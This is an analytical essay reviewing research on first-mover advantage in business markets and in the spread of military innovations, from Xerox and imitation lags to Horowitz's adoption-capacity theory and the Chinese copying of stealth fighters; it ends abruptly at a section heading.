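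Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A 2004 study of 45 office products and consumer durables, which Lieberman and Montgomery describe, found that on average they shortened pioneers' survival, the opposite of what one might expect. Later work suggests that network effects help a pioneer if its customers can keep using their old equipment with the next generation of the product but can't mix it with a rival's, and hurt if the new generation doesn't work with the old one. CBS had an early color television system, but people with black-and-white sets couldn't receive its broadcasts. Color television took off only after RCA introduced a compatible system.

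### Why leads end

Three mechanisms work against pioneers: free-riding, changes in technology or demand, and inertia. Followers free-ride when they use what the pioneer paid to learn, including which designs work and what customers want. Pioneers can spend heavily on this. Robinson and colleagues cite a survey of 177 start-up ventures in which half of the first entrants spent more than 50% of their sales revenue on research and development in the first two years, compared with 11% of early followers.

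A new technology can make the pioneer's experience worthless. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer and did very well until personal computers replaced minicomputers. A successful firm is also slow to switch because it doesn't want to undercut its existing factories and products. The old technology may still be growing when its replacement appears, which makes the threat easy to overlook.

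*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) models how these forces interact. In the model, the pioneer can choose the most attractive position in a market where tastes differ, while later entrants can use newer technology to make a better product at lower cost (the "vintage effect"). The pioneer can hold the largest group of customers when people want different things, as with flavors of food, leaving newcomers to serve smaller groups. But if everyone wants the same thing, such as a sharper picture, a newcomer with a better product can take customers from the whole market.

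They compared the model with data on vintage effects in 36 product categories. Pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often where later technology brought large improvements. In the 12 categories where the researchers could also measure what consumers valued, pioneers did better when variety mattered more and worse when quality mattered more. Twelve categories is a small sample, but the pattern would help explain why Golder and Tellis found so many more failures among durable goods.

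In *Entry-timing strategies*, Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013) reviewed the field and found several studies agreeing that fast technological change makes an early advantage very hard to keep. The advantage also depends on the pioneer's ability. In hard disks, early entry helped only firms with strong technology, and weak pioneers survived less often than other firms, including late entrants.

A pioneer may also depend on technology that it doesn't control. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of the machines that print patterns on computer chips. Firms that were first with a new generation of machine did badly if other companies hadn't yet solved the problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings that the machine needed.

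### Was Xerox a pioneer?

Some of the disagreement is about which firm counts as first. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because 3M's Thermofax copier had been on sale since 1950. Robinson and colleagues argue that Xerox opened a different market. Earlier machines needed coated paper, and each copy was a nuisance to make and cost 19 to 25 cents. Xerox's machine used plain paper at roughly 5 cents a page, and people began copying things they would never have copied before.

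Robinson and colleagues reclassified eight of Golder and Tellis's 36 markets in this way:

| Product | Pioneer in Golder and Tellis | Pioneer in Robinson and colleagues | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 3M, 1950 | Xerox, 1959 | First to use plain paper |
| Cameras | Daguerreotype, 1839 | Kodak, 1888 | First for amateurs |
| Chocolate | Whitman's, 1842 | Hershey, 1903 | Single bars, not blocks of a pound or more |
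| Disposable diapers | Chux, 1950 | Pampers, 1966 | First for everyday home use |
| Sewing machines | Four firms, 1849 | Singer, 1851 | First for home use |
| Light beer | Trommer's, 1961 | Miller Lite, 1975 | First with national distribution |
| Instant photography | Dubroni, 1864 | Polaroid, 1947 | Dubroni's camera was not a close substitute |
| Safety razors | Star, 1876 | Gillette, 1903 | First on a national scale |

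The number of pioneers still leading their markets rises from four of 36 to 12, or from 11% to 33%. The 95% interval for the new figure runs from about 20% to 50%, so its upper end roughly matches the PIMS finding that almost half of pioneers lead. The failure rate would also fall, to as little as 25% (nine of 36) if all eight replaced pioneers were among the failures.

Some of these changes are reasonable. Trommer's Red Letter beer was on sale for about six weeks and few people had the chance to buy it, so it is weak evidence about the rewards of being first. But Robinson and colleagues count a pioneer as having entered the market only if it reaches a "competitive scale", which excludes many failures by definition.

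All eight changes also go in the same direction, making the current leader the pioneer. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that market boundaries usually become clear only after customers have accepted a product, and that nobody could have known in 1958 that plain-paper copying was a separate market. That makes the method circular as a test of whether pioneers succeed, because a product's success is what reveals that it had its own market. Golder and Tellis warned of this when they objected that narrow enough categories make every leader a pioneer. They added that pioneers did no better in the five narrower categories in their own sample, such as light beer and diet cola, where none of the five pioneers still led.

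A consistent narrow definition would also keep the older markets in the count. If plain-paper copying is a separate market, so is coated-paper copying, which 3M pioneered. Five of the eight changes split a market like this, and the other three disqualify the earlier seller. Adding the five older markets back gives 12 leading pioneers in 41 markets, or 29%, though the share would be higher if any of the older pioneers still leads its own smaller market.

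Xerox overtook 3M with a better technology nine years after the Thermofax went on sale, and then began a lead of its own. A count of technological leads should include both, whichever firm was the "real" pioneer. Studies of pioneers mostly track the original entrant if they use the broad definition, and the firm whose improvement changed the market if they use the narrow one.

### Share and profit point different ways

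Most of the studies that favor pioneers measure market share. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, looked at profit in samples of consumer and industrial businesses. They found the usual advantage on the demand side, but pioneers' higher costs more than canceled it. Pioneers made more profit than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about competing products could together make the profit advantage last.

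In simple averages that Robinson and colleagues took from PIMS, mature consumer businesses that had been pioneers earned a return on investment of 25%, compared with 19% for early followers and 16% for late entrants. Boulding and Christen also used PIMS, so the conflict probably comes from their method, which allowed for differences between firms that choose to go first and firms that wait. In any case, the order of entry explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in returns.

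The evidence on the early years is also less clear than Boulding and Christen's result suggests. A 1988 study of start-up businesses found that pioneers had an average return on sales of −40% in their first four years, compared with −13% for early followers. Among businesses five to eight years old, pioneers had the higher average return, 11% compared with 6%, but that group includes only businesses that had survived that long.

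The choice of measure affects findings across the literature. In *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) examined which research methods were associated with finding an advantage. Tests that used market share were much more likely to find one than tests that used profit or survival. So were tests in industries that researchers had selected individually, and tests that ignored the strength of competing firms. The data suggested that a test using none of the practices they questioned would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

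VanderWerf and Mahon also found little sign that leaving out failed firms changed the results, which seems to conflict with Golder and Tellis. The two findings are compatible if survivorship bias mainly inflates the size of the advantage. VanderWerf and Mahon examined whether each test found an advantage at all, and a study could be right about that while greatly exaggerating how much pioneers gain.

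### When chance decides who goes first

Choosing pioneers at random would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of being first from the effect of being good. Washington State came close to this when its lottery for marijuana shop licenses randomized the order in which shops opened in each local market. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, another Purdue dissertation, used the lottery to measure the effect of opening early and found an advantage that lasted four quarters. Shops selling similar products under the same state rules have few of the mechanisms that protect a lead, so a year is probably near the low end of what a pioneer could expect. Still, it is much shorter than the decades that studies of surviving brands suggest.

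Lieberman has become more skeptical of first-mover advantage. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026, though he thinks being first is better in some circumstances. He thinks large companies should follow quickly once a pioneer has paid to create the market, but that small start-ups have no good option except to pioneer a market or a niche.

His verdict is harsher than Robinson and Min's survival rates suggest. The difference may lie in firms that fail before launch, while they are still trying to turn an idea into something they can sell. Robinson and Min suspect that this is when a would-be pioneer faces the greatest risk, but nobody has yet measured how many firms fail at that stage.

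## How quickly do rivals copy a new product?

VisiCalc, the first easy-to-use spreadsheet program, went on sale in May 1979 and had a rival, SuperCalc, nine months later. But it remained the dominant spreadsheet for more than three and a half years, until Lotus 1-2-3, released in January 1983, overtook it, as Poletti, Engelland and Ling recount in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*. The counts of pioneers measure how long firms stay in front. The time before a rival product appears is usually shorter, and it shrank a great deal over the twentieth century.

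### From 33 years to three

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how many years passed between a product's first sale and the entry of competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. The interval shrank by about 3% a year, halving every 23 or 24 years.

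The later figure fits the typical three-year gap that Robinson and Min found in industrial markets. The two results aren't fully independent, because both pairs of researchers used the *Thomas Register* to determine when firms entered a market.

Agarwal and Gort considered why the interval might have grown as well as why it might have shrunk. More complicated products, for instance, could be harder to copy. They attribute most of the fall to the weakening of the pioneer's absolute cost advantage, which is its ability to make the product more cheaply than a newcomer could, perhaps because its staff know something that nobody else does. As knowledge and skills moved more easily between firms, newcomers could learn the same things. Growing markets also shortened the interval, since a bigger market has room for a second seller.

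These causes are hard to separate with 46 products, because communications, the movement of skilled workers and the size of markets all increased over the same century. A single patent couldn't have kept rivals away for 33 years, because American patents lasted 17 years at the time. Market size may have mattered a good deal in the early cases, since some products may have had no competitor because few people were buying them. The long intervals may therefore partly reflect a lack of interest, as with the Moon landings.

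The dates are also rough because the *Register* came out once a year, so an interval could be wrong by up to a year in either direction. That hardly matters for an interval of 33 years, but it matters a lot for one of 3.4 years. The year a product was first listed may also differ from the year a firm first sold it. *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998), which used the *Register* for a related set of 33 products, gives 1934 as the year of commercial introduction for paint, although people had been buying paint for centuries.

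Disagreements over which firm came first also affect these intervals. For personal computers, Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) add two candidates to those in the earlier counts, the Mark-8 and the MCM-70, both from 1974. In yearly data, two firms that start in the same year have an interval of zero, though one may have been alone in the market for months.

### What a list of 46 successes leaves out

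Agarwal and Gort chose innovations that looked important in hindsight, so a product that flopped and that nobody copied had little chance of making the list. Success attracts rivals, so the intervals are probably shorter than they would be for a random new product. But Poletti and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. The list included patented drugs, which rivals are slow to copy, and left out food, drinks and household cleaners, which they can copy quickly.

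With so few products, one or two slow cases can also change the average a lot. If the earliest group contained ten innovations, and rivals copied seven after 15 years and three after 75, the average would be 33 years but the median only 15. Poletti and colleagues report that the 3.4-year average for the latest group comes from just five products. Their intervals add up to 17 years, so all five could have taken three or four years, or four could have taken about a year and one 12. Either way, the fall is too large to dismiss, but the typical product of 1900 may have had a rival much sooner than the average interval.

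Recent products also had less time to go without a rival. By 2001, a product launched in 1980 could have gone at most 21 years without one, while a product launched in 1900 could have gone a century. If Agarwal and Gort left out recent products that still had no competitor, part of the decline comes from that omission. Including those products as censored leads, meaning leads that had not yet ended when the data were collected, would avoid the problem.

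A change in the kinds of product on the list could also produce a downward trend. If the list moved from slow-to-copy products toward quick-to-copy ones, the intervals would shorten even if each kind of product took as long to copy as ever. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, which studied adoption by households rather than copying by rivals, found that purchasing power, demographics and the nature of the products explained nearly all of the change in adoption speed over time.

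### How rivals find out

In a 1985 article based on data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. The details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals will often hear about the project by the halfway point and may start their own before the product goes on sale.

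*First-mover/pioneer strategies* lists several ways rivals learn about a new product: employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, customers talk, visitors tour factories, and competitors buy the product and take it apart. Information about manufacturing processes spreads more slowly, presumably because competitors can't buy a process the way they can buy a product.

Some of the leakage is deliberate. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how engineers need is so specialized that nobody has published it. An engineer can work it out alone, which may be slow and expensive, or ask someone who already knows. The person most likely to know is often an engineer at a competing firm.

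Rivals need more than knowledge of how a product works to make it. In research published in 1981, Mansfield found that copying a patented innovation cost imitators about 65% as much as the pioneer had spent. Rivals had copied 60% of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction.

If rivals copied a constant fraction of the remaining innovations each year, that fraction would be 1 − 0.4^(1/4), or about 20%, and they would have copied half after about three years. This is close to Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years for roughly the same period. Rivals could usually learn the technical details within a year, so not knowing them probably accounts for less than half of the delay. The rest would be the time rivals needed to decide whether to copy the product, develop their own version and set up production. Patents may also have delayed some of them.

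Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found that the most common lag before one firm cited another's work averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, as they should be, because a citation appears only after someone has used the earlier work and published something new. They are closer to the time a firm needs to build on a rival's idea than to the time it needs to hear about it.

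### Secrecy, patents and head starts

If secrets leak this quickly, firms must have other ways to profit from new products. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed research executives in more than 100 manufacturing industries about what protected their innovations (*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, 1987). According to *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they found that a head start and the learning curve were relatively important in many industries, while patents were important in fewer. Earlier studies had found that aircraft and semiconductor firms relied mainly on the same two advantages, head starts and learning curves. Other research stressed marketing and customer service.

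Patents are much more valuable for drugs than in many other industries. A drug patent can cover an exact molecule, which competitors that know it could otherwise often make cheaply. In those other industries, a rival can design a slightly different product that does the same job without infringing the patent.

A head start can protect a firm even when its rivals know everything about the product. While they are building factories, the pioneer is already selling, cutting costs and working on the next version. The survey therefore doesn't conflict with Mansfield's evidence on leaks. It also suggests that the shrinking intervals Agarwal and Gort found are a real loss for pioneers, because many firms relied most on their head start.

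How much a shorter head start hurts a pioneer depends on how long its product sells. A one-year lead covers half the life of a product that sells for two years, but only a twentieth of the life of one that sells for 20. If product lives shrink in proportion to the time rivals take to copy, a pioneer could still be alone in the market for the same share of its product's life. The executives were also giving opinions about their industries, and a manager may credit a head start for profits that came from a better product.

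### Intervals since the 1980s

Vakratsas, Rao and Kalyanaram (2003), in *An Empirical Analysis of Follower Entry Timing Decisions*, studied whether followers enter soon after a pioneer or take longer to develop a brand that customers like better. They found that followers mainly hurried, and that later followers had the better-liked brands. Followers also entered more quickly in newer product categories, though not quickly enough to cancel the pioneer's advantage. The data end in 1984 and come from ASSESSOR, the database that Golder and Tellis criticized for covering only survivors.

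Poletti and colleagues extended the measurements to 2004. They went through every new-product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 onward and kept 630 products that three researchers unanimously judged "new to the world". They then searched newspapers, databases and trade journals for the first rival to announce something similar. Among the products that had a rival, the average time between the two announcements fell from 377 days in 1985 to 171 days in 2004.

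The 1985 figure is less than a third of Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years, probably more because of the products studied than the dates. Of the 423 imitated products in the sample, 195 (46%) were food, drinks, soaps, cosmetics and the like, while Agarwal's related list includes jet engines and nuclear reactors. Poletti and colleagues excluded drugs and cars because publicity before launch made it hard to tell when rivals first learned the details. They also dated rivals' entry from announcements, which can come before a firm is able to sell the product.

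The other 207 products, a third of the total, had no imitator, and the averages leave them out. If we count them as censored, the median is the time by which rivals had copied 315 of the 630 products. That is about three-quarters of the 423 products they copied, so this median is longer than the median for copied products alone.

The longest interval on that list was 625 days. The search probably missed some slower imitators, because it would be surprising if rivals copied two-thirds of new products within 21 months and none after that. If it did miss some, the true average is higher than the published one.

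The figure for 2004 may also be too low. If the search for rivals stopped when the study period ended, a product launched in October 2004 could count as copied only if a rival appeared within three months. Such a cutoff can't explain the whole decline, because the yearly averages had been below 365 days since 1993, and no interval in the sample was long enough for it to affect launches before 2003.

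Poletti and colleagues conclude that the interval shrank at the same rate as in Agarwal and Gort's data, but they seem to have compared different units. They compare their own figure, a fall of 0.031 *years* per year, with Agarwal and Gort's figure of 0.0293. The latter can't be in years, because the interval would then have fallen by less than three years in a century. It makes sense as a proportional fall of about 3% a year, which matches the drop from 33 years to 3.4. The fall from 377 days to 171 over 19 years is about 4% a year, so the decline continued until 2004 and may have been slightly faster.

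Third entrants didn't speed up in the same way. They arrived an average of 115 days after the second firm, and this gap barely changed over the 20 years. Only 158 of the 630 products attracted a third firm. Poletti and colleagues suggest that firms hurry to be second, but that those that lose that race may prefer to take their time and get the product right.

These averages measure how soon the quickest rival arrives, which can differ greatly from the lag of any particular follower. Dacko, Stoneman and Kastrinaki (2015), in *New Product Introduction*, studied 99 firms that followed others into low-fat foods in the United States in the 1990s. Some launched a competing product within months, while others took more than six years, although the recipes can't have been secret for most of that time. The researchers divided the delay into four stages: noticing the market, becoming interested in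 it, developing a product and launching it. Firms' speed differed at every stage and was related to how well they could absorb information from outside the company.

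## Why do some military innovations spread faster than others?

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the United States and Japan were the first to see it as a floating airfield whose planes could attack on their own. Britain was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so that planes could spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship.

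In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some innovations reach many armed forces and others reach only a few. He argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs enough money to buy or build the hardware and an organization flexible enough to change its recruiting, training and operations.

### New weapons and new ways of fighting

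Horowitz distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which is a major change in how a force organizes and fights. His 2018 article applying the theory to AI, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of Prussia. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move its forces quickly. This gave it a military lead without a technological one. Britain, by contrast, had a technological lead in aircraft carriers that did not become a military lead.

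Horowitz dates a lead from the "demonstration point", when a first mover's actions show other states what the innovation can do, according to Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, a critical assessment of the theory. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. This date is sensible for timing other states' reactions, but it can leave out years when the leader already had the technology. The choice of starting date can even change who the leader was. Britain led in carriers if the lead is dated from 1918, but the United States or Japan did if it is dated from the use of carriers as floating airfields.

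### Money and organizational capital

Horowitz uses the term "financial intensity" for how much money it takes to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, but also on whether the technology has civilian uses. Railways spread quickly because businesses wanted to ship goods, so no state could easily keep a lead in them. Stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect, has only military uses, so no commercial market helps to spread it.

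Organizational capital is a force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz takes the idea from business research, where it means the part of a firm's stock-market value that its physical assets don't account for. Armed forces have no share price, so he uses three indirect measures, which the Yale Review of International Studies describes:

- **Critical task focus** is how broadly a force defines its job. Horowitz judges this from internal documents. The US Marine Corps defines its job more broadly than the US Army does, which should make it more open to new methods.
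- **Experimentation** is how much a force spends on trying out disruptive ideas, which he takes from budgets.
- **Organizational age** is the time since the country last changed regime or lost a major war. Older forces should be more rigid.

To judge how much organizational capital an innovation demands, he looks at how much the first force to use it had. A state that tries to adopt should succeed only if it meets two conditions:

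money available ≥ money required

organizational capital available ≥ organizational capital required

A rich state can't make up for a rigid military just by spending more on equipment. Threats, geography and domestic politics also affect whether a state tries to adopt an innovation.

### Four combinations

Horowitz expects both kinds of demand to slow an innovation's spread. High costs favor states that are already powerful, while heavy organizational demands give the first mover a longer advantage. Applied to the four possible combinations, these rules give roughly the following predictions:

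| Cost | Organizational change | Spread | Who gains | First mover's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest | Rich states that can also reorganize | Longest |
| High | Low | Slow, mainly among rich states | Existing great powers | Shorter, ending once another state can pay |
| Low | High | Uneven | Newer, more flexible forces | Long over rigid rivals |
| Low | Low | Fastest | Weaker states | Shortest |

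The predictions are all relative. They imply that a lead in aircraft carriers should last longer than a lead in something cheap and simple, but not whether the carrier lead should last five years or fifty.

Horowitz rates four innovations by how much money and organizational change they require. Carrier warfare is high on both, nuclear weapons are high on cost and low on organization, suicide terrorism is low on cost and high on organization, and the all-big-gun battleship is medium on both. None is low on both, so the book has no example of the kind of innovation that should give the shortest lead.

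### Carriers

To adopt carrier warfare, a navy must learn to run the carrier, launch and recover its planes, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been trying for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent.

The number of states that count as adopters of carrier warfare depends on the standard. According to a review in the Yale Review of International Studies, the book counts a state only if it can operate a very large carrier together with its escorts, which leaves the United States as the only adopter today. The reviewer thinks this is too strict and would include France, whose *Charles de Gaulle* is smaller but also launches planes by catapult.

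On the strict standard, the United States has been the only country to qualify since Japan lost its carrier fleet in the Second World War. If France counts, the United States leads only in quality. The definition therefore matters as much here as it did for Xerox.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive to develop but fairly easy to fit into an existing force. Even a crude one is enormously powerful, so a follower can gain a great deal without matching the leader's quality. The time until a second state has any working weapon is therefore especially important. The American monopoly lasted four years, which is consistent with the idea that innovations give a shorter advantage when they need little reorganization.

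Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Horowitz expects the cost of acquiring them to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain experience, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. A state can also spread the expense over many years. Many states that could build a bomb have instead chosen American protection and accepted the obligations of an alliance.

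The Yale Review of International Studies cites North Korea as a counterexample, since it built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. South Korea abandoned its program once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Both cases suggest that how much a state wants a weapon can matter more than how rich it is. Falling costs may explain part of North Korea's success, but testing that would require estimating what a bomb cost at each date without relying on which states succeeded.

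### The all-big-gun battleship

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and was faster and better protected. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany started behind but gained on Britain because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace or rebuild.

This way of losing a lead differs from those in the studies of imitation. Britain was first with the new ship, but that ship made Britain's much larger lead in old ships worthless. Leading in a new technology can therefore reduce the leader's overall advantage.

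Japan also caught up quickly. In 1905 most of its warships were British-made. By 1912–13 it was commissioning two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. It had bought foreign ships, studied them and improved on the designs.

### Suicide terrorism

Horowitz has by far the most data on suicide terrorism. His *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) dates its modern period from the attacks by Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia group, in 1982 and 1983. The equipment was cheap, but a group had to change how it recruited and trained people and accept the loss of members. He argues that long-established groups, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country, found these changes hard because they had built their command structures and reputations around other methods.

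He began with 823 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. To remove groups that barely existed, he kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 (18%) had adopted suicide attacks. He then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to see whether younger groups were more likely to adopt. His simplest model amounts to

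*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.407 + 0.066*a*))

where *p* is the probability that a group adopted and *a* is its age. Hamas, aged 18, comes out at about 17%, and the Provisional IRA, aged 37, at about 5%.

When Horowitz let the effect of a group's age on its adoption of suicide bombing differ between religious and other groups, the effect was statistically significant only for religious ones. Their estimated probability of adopting it was 50 to 60% up to age five, 27% at 15 and 15% at 22. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5%. Horowitz thinks religious networks passed on practical knowledge, although these networks could cross doctrinal lines. Al-Qaeda, which is Sunni, sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, which is Shia, before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa.

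The case is evidence about how methods spread, but not about how long an advantage over rivals lasts. As Horowitz points out, terrorist groups mostly fight governments rather than each other. Hezbollah therefore lost little when other groups adopted its methods, and it seems to have helped train some of them.

### Alternatives to adoption

A state that can't or won't adopt an innovation can instead try to counter it, join an alliance against the leader, side with the leader, or become neutral. Most countries have responded to aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can threaten a carrier and cost much less than building one. Such responses can reduce the benefit of a lead without ending it.

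Stealth aircraft are a current example. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute writes that stealth has given the United States an operational advantage for more than four decades, and that China has tried to copy it and to counter it. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports that the sensors meant to detect stealth aircraft are unproven or have serious limitations. But China also combines data from radars, passive detectors and satellites, and the article quotes an expert who considers the combined system formidable. The American lead in stealth could therefore lose some of its military value even while China's stealth aircraft remain inferior.

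### Does the theory pass its tests?

Horowitz chose four cases that differ in cost and organizational difficulty, which helps show how the theory works. But four cases are too few to show how often the theory is right. All four are also famous, and leaving out innovations that looked promising but failed risks survivorship bias.

The argument also risks being circular if organizational capital is hard to measure, because researchers may infer from a force's success that it had enough. Horowitz acknowledges this problem and says researchers should measure capacity just before the innovation appears. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies argues that his measures are too vague to prevent it. It adds that an old organization may have survived because it adapts well, so age could indicate more capacity rather than less. Using the first mover to set the requirement could also overstate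 it, because that force may be more flexible than the innovation requires.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the most detailed challenge in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), which reanalyzed the terrorism data. They first object to using age to measure flexibility and propose using size instead. Clayton Christensen's research on disruptive innovation, which Horowitz cites, concerns the difficulties of large firms, and includes old firms that adapted and young ones that didn't.

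Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a wider range of management research and gives no reason to expect size to matter. *Authors' Response* (2015) argues that some of this research discusses size as well as age, and that Horowitz had himself suggested in a footnote that larger groups might be less likely to adopt. In the Gillis' tests, size either had no effect or made adoption more likely. Horowitz objected that their size categories were too coarse, since one ran from 100 to 1,000 members. According to the Gillis, Horowitz's own tests of size gave similar results.

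Their objection to how Horowitz calculated age seems more serious. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and disappeared a year later has an age of 23. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so they all have ages of five or less. The high probability for religious groups in their "first five years" is therefore a probability for groups founded from 2001 onward. These groups may have been more flexible, but they also formed when suicide attacks were already common, and some may have formed to carry them out.

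Horowitz replied that the important distinction is between groups formed before and after the method's debut in the early 1980s. He also ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped operating. The Gillis responded that these tests still can't separate flexibility from the period in which a group formed. They seem right about that. A better test would compare groups of different ages that were active at the same time.

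The Gillis also argue that Horowitz treats every group that didn't adopt as unable to. They expected groups to have more reason to adopt when they faced well-protected armies, and measured protection by the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers. Once they included this measure, the effect of founding date was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz reasonably objected that tank numbers are a poor measure of how well a government protects police stations and bases, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the decade in which such attacks became most prominent. The Gillis' results weaken the evidence that rigidity kept groups from adopting, but don't show that it had no effect. The Gillis still think organization matters for other innovations, including drones.

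### Has copying weapons become harder?

Horowitz has written that specific technologies aren't difficult to copy, which leaves organization as the main obstacle. Gilli and Gilli (2019) dispute this in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, arguing that advanced weapons have become so complex that the hardware itself now takes much longer to copy, despite global trade and computer espionage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, compared with 5.6 million for the F-35 of 2015.

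One reason some military innovations spread slowly is that followers need much better laboratories, machines and engineers than they used to. The Soviet Union obtained information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to use it. Another reason is that much of the know-how exists only in the experience of the people who did the work. The United States took ten years and spent more than $90 million to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

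The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships when the *Dreadnought* appeared, and its navy had discouraged research on turbines and long-range guns. Germany still copied the ship within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were making modern turbines, and Germany was ahead in some areas, such as armor. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

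China had more help in copying the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and China obtained the wreck of an older American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. From 2010 to 2015, China spent about $22 billion developing a jet engine for its combat aircraft. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, but the Gillis judged that its shape was easier to detect than the F-22's, its engines were weaker and its software was probably worse.

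The timings for Germany and China start at different points. Germany's three to five years are counted from the appearance of the *Dreadnought*, while the twenty years often given for China are counted from the start of its own project. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, so China's first stealth fighter of any quality came 12 years after the F-22. The lag in quality was longer and had not ended when the Gillis wrote. China was slower to copy on either measure, but the 12-year figure is the fairer comparison with the arrival of Germany's first ships.

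Complexity slows leaders too. The F-22 took the United States about twenty years to develop, which was longer than China's lag. The Gillis emphasize that copying saved China little time or money. They put the saving at 14 to 20% per plane, but the prices they cite ($100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22) give 16 to 30%. That is still modest for a country with access to so many stolen designs.

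The cases may differ partly because the followers started with different industrial capabilities. Germany had some of the world's best steel and chemical firms in 1906. In the late 1990s China could assemble newer foreign fighters, but it could design only fighters based on Soviet models from the 1950s and 1960s. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* describes how Argentina, Egypt and India failed to develop their own jet fighters during the Cold War, even though they hired leading German designers. Those planes were far simpler than an F-22, so a weak industrial base can stop a follower even when the technology is much less complex than today's.

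Japan's F-2 fighter supports the Gillis' claim that copying no longer saves money. Japan developed it from the American F-16 in the 1980s and 1990s. Even though Japan was rich, technically advanced and had American help, the F-2 still cost at least twice as much as the F-16C and was only about as good.

Robert Farley noted in The Diplomat (2019) that the Gillis' argument contradicts a common assumption that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. If the Gillis are right, first-mover advantages in weapons may be growing, while those of firms have been shrinking. Farley also objected that China trailed only the United States in stealth, and the Gillis replied that being second may mean little (*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, The Diplomat, 2019). Farley and the Gillis are partly measuring different things. China has overtaken every other follower, which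 is evidence that it learns quickly, but the second-best plane can still lose most of its fights with the best.

More recent assessments are mixed. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes a Pentagon report that places China at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies, but also lists the difficulty of copying as one of the limits on China's strategy. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the J-20 is still much easier to detect than American stealth fighters. It adds that the United States had been the only country with operational stealth bombers for 27 years. China has been developing one, so a lack of interest doesn't explain this lead.

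### No table of how long leads last

Horowitz ranks innovations by how fast they should spread, and the Gillis argue that complex weapons now spread more slowly, but none of this work gives the share of military leads that end within five, ten or twenty years.

Horowitz's book includes a survival model, which can handle unfinished cases, but only for nuclear weapons, according to the table of contents posted by Erickson (2011). Such a model can use data on many countries to estimate how a state's chance of getting the bomb changes over time. But nuclear weapons provide only one observation of how long a first mover's monopoly lasts, because only one state was first. A frequency table of monopoly lengths would need that observation for dozens of weapons, including the cheap and simple ones that Horowitz's four cases leave out.

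## How long have states been alone with a new weapon?

The closest thing to such a frequency table is a data set from Correlates of War, a long-running academic project that collects records of wars and military power. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) traces the adoption of 29 weapons, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, by nearly every state from 1816 to 2023. The journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 weapons, including ballistic missiles.

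### Which weapons they counted

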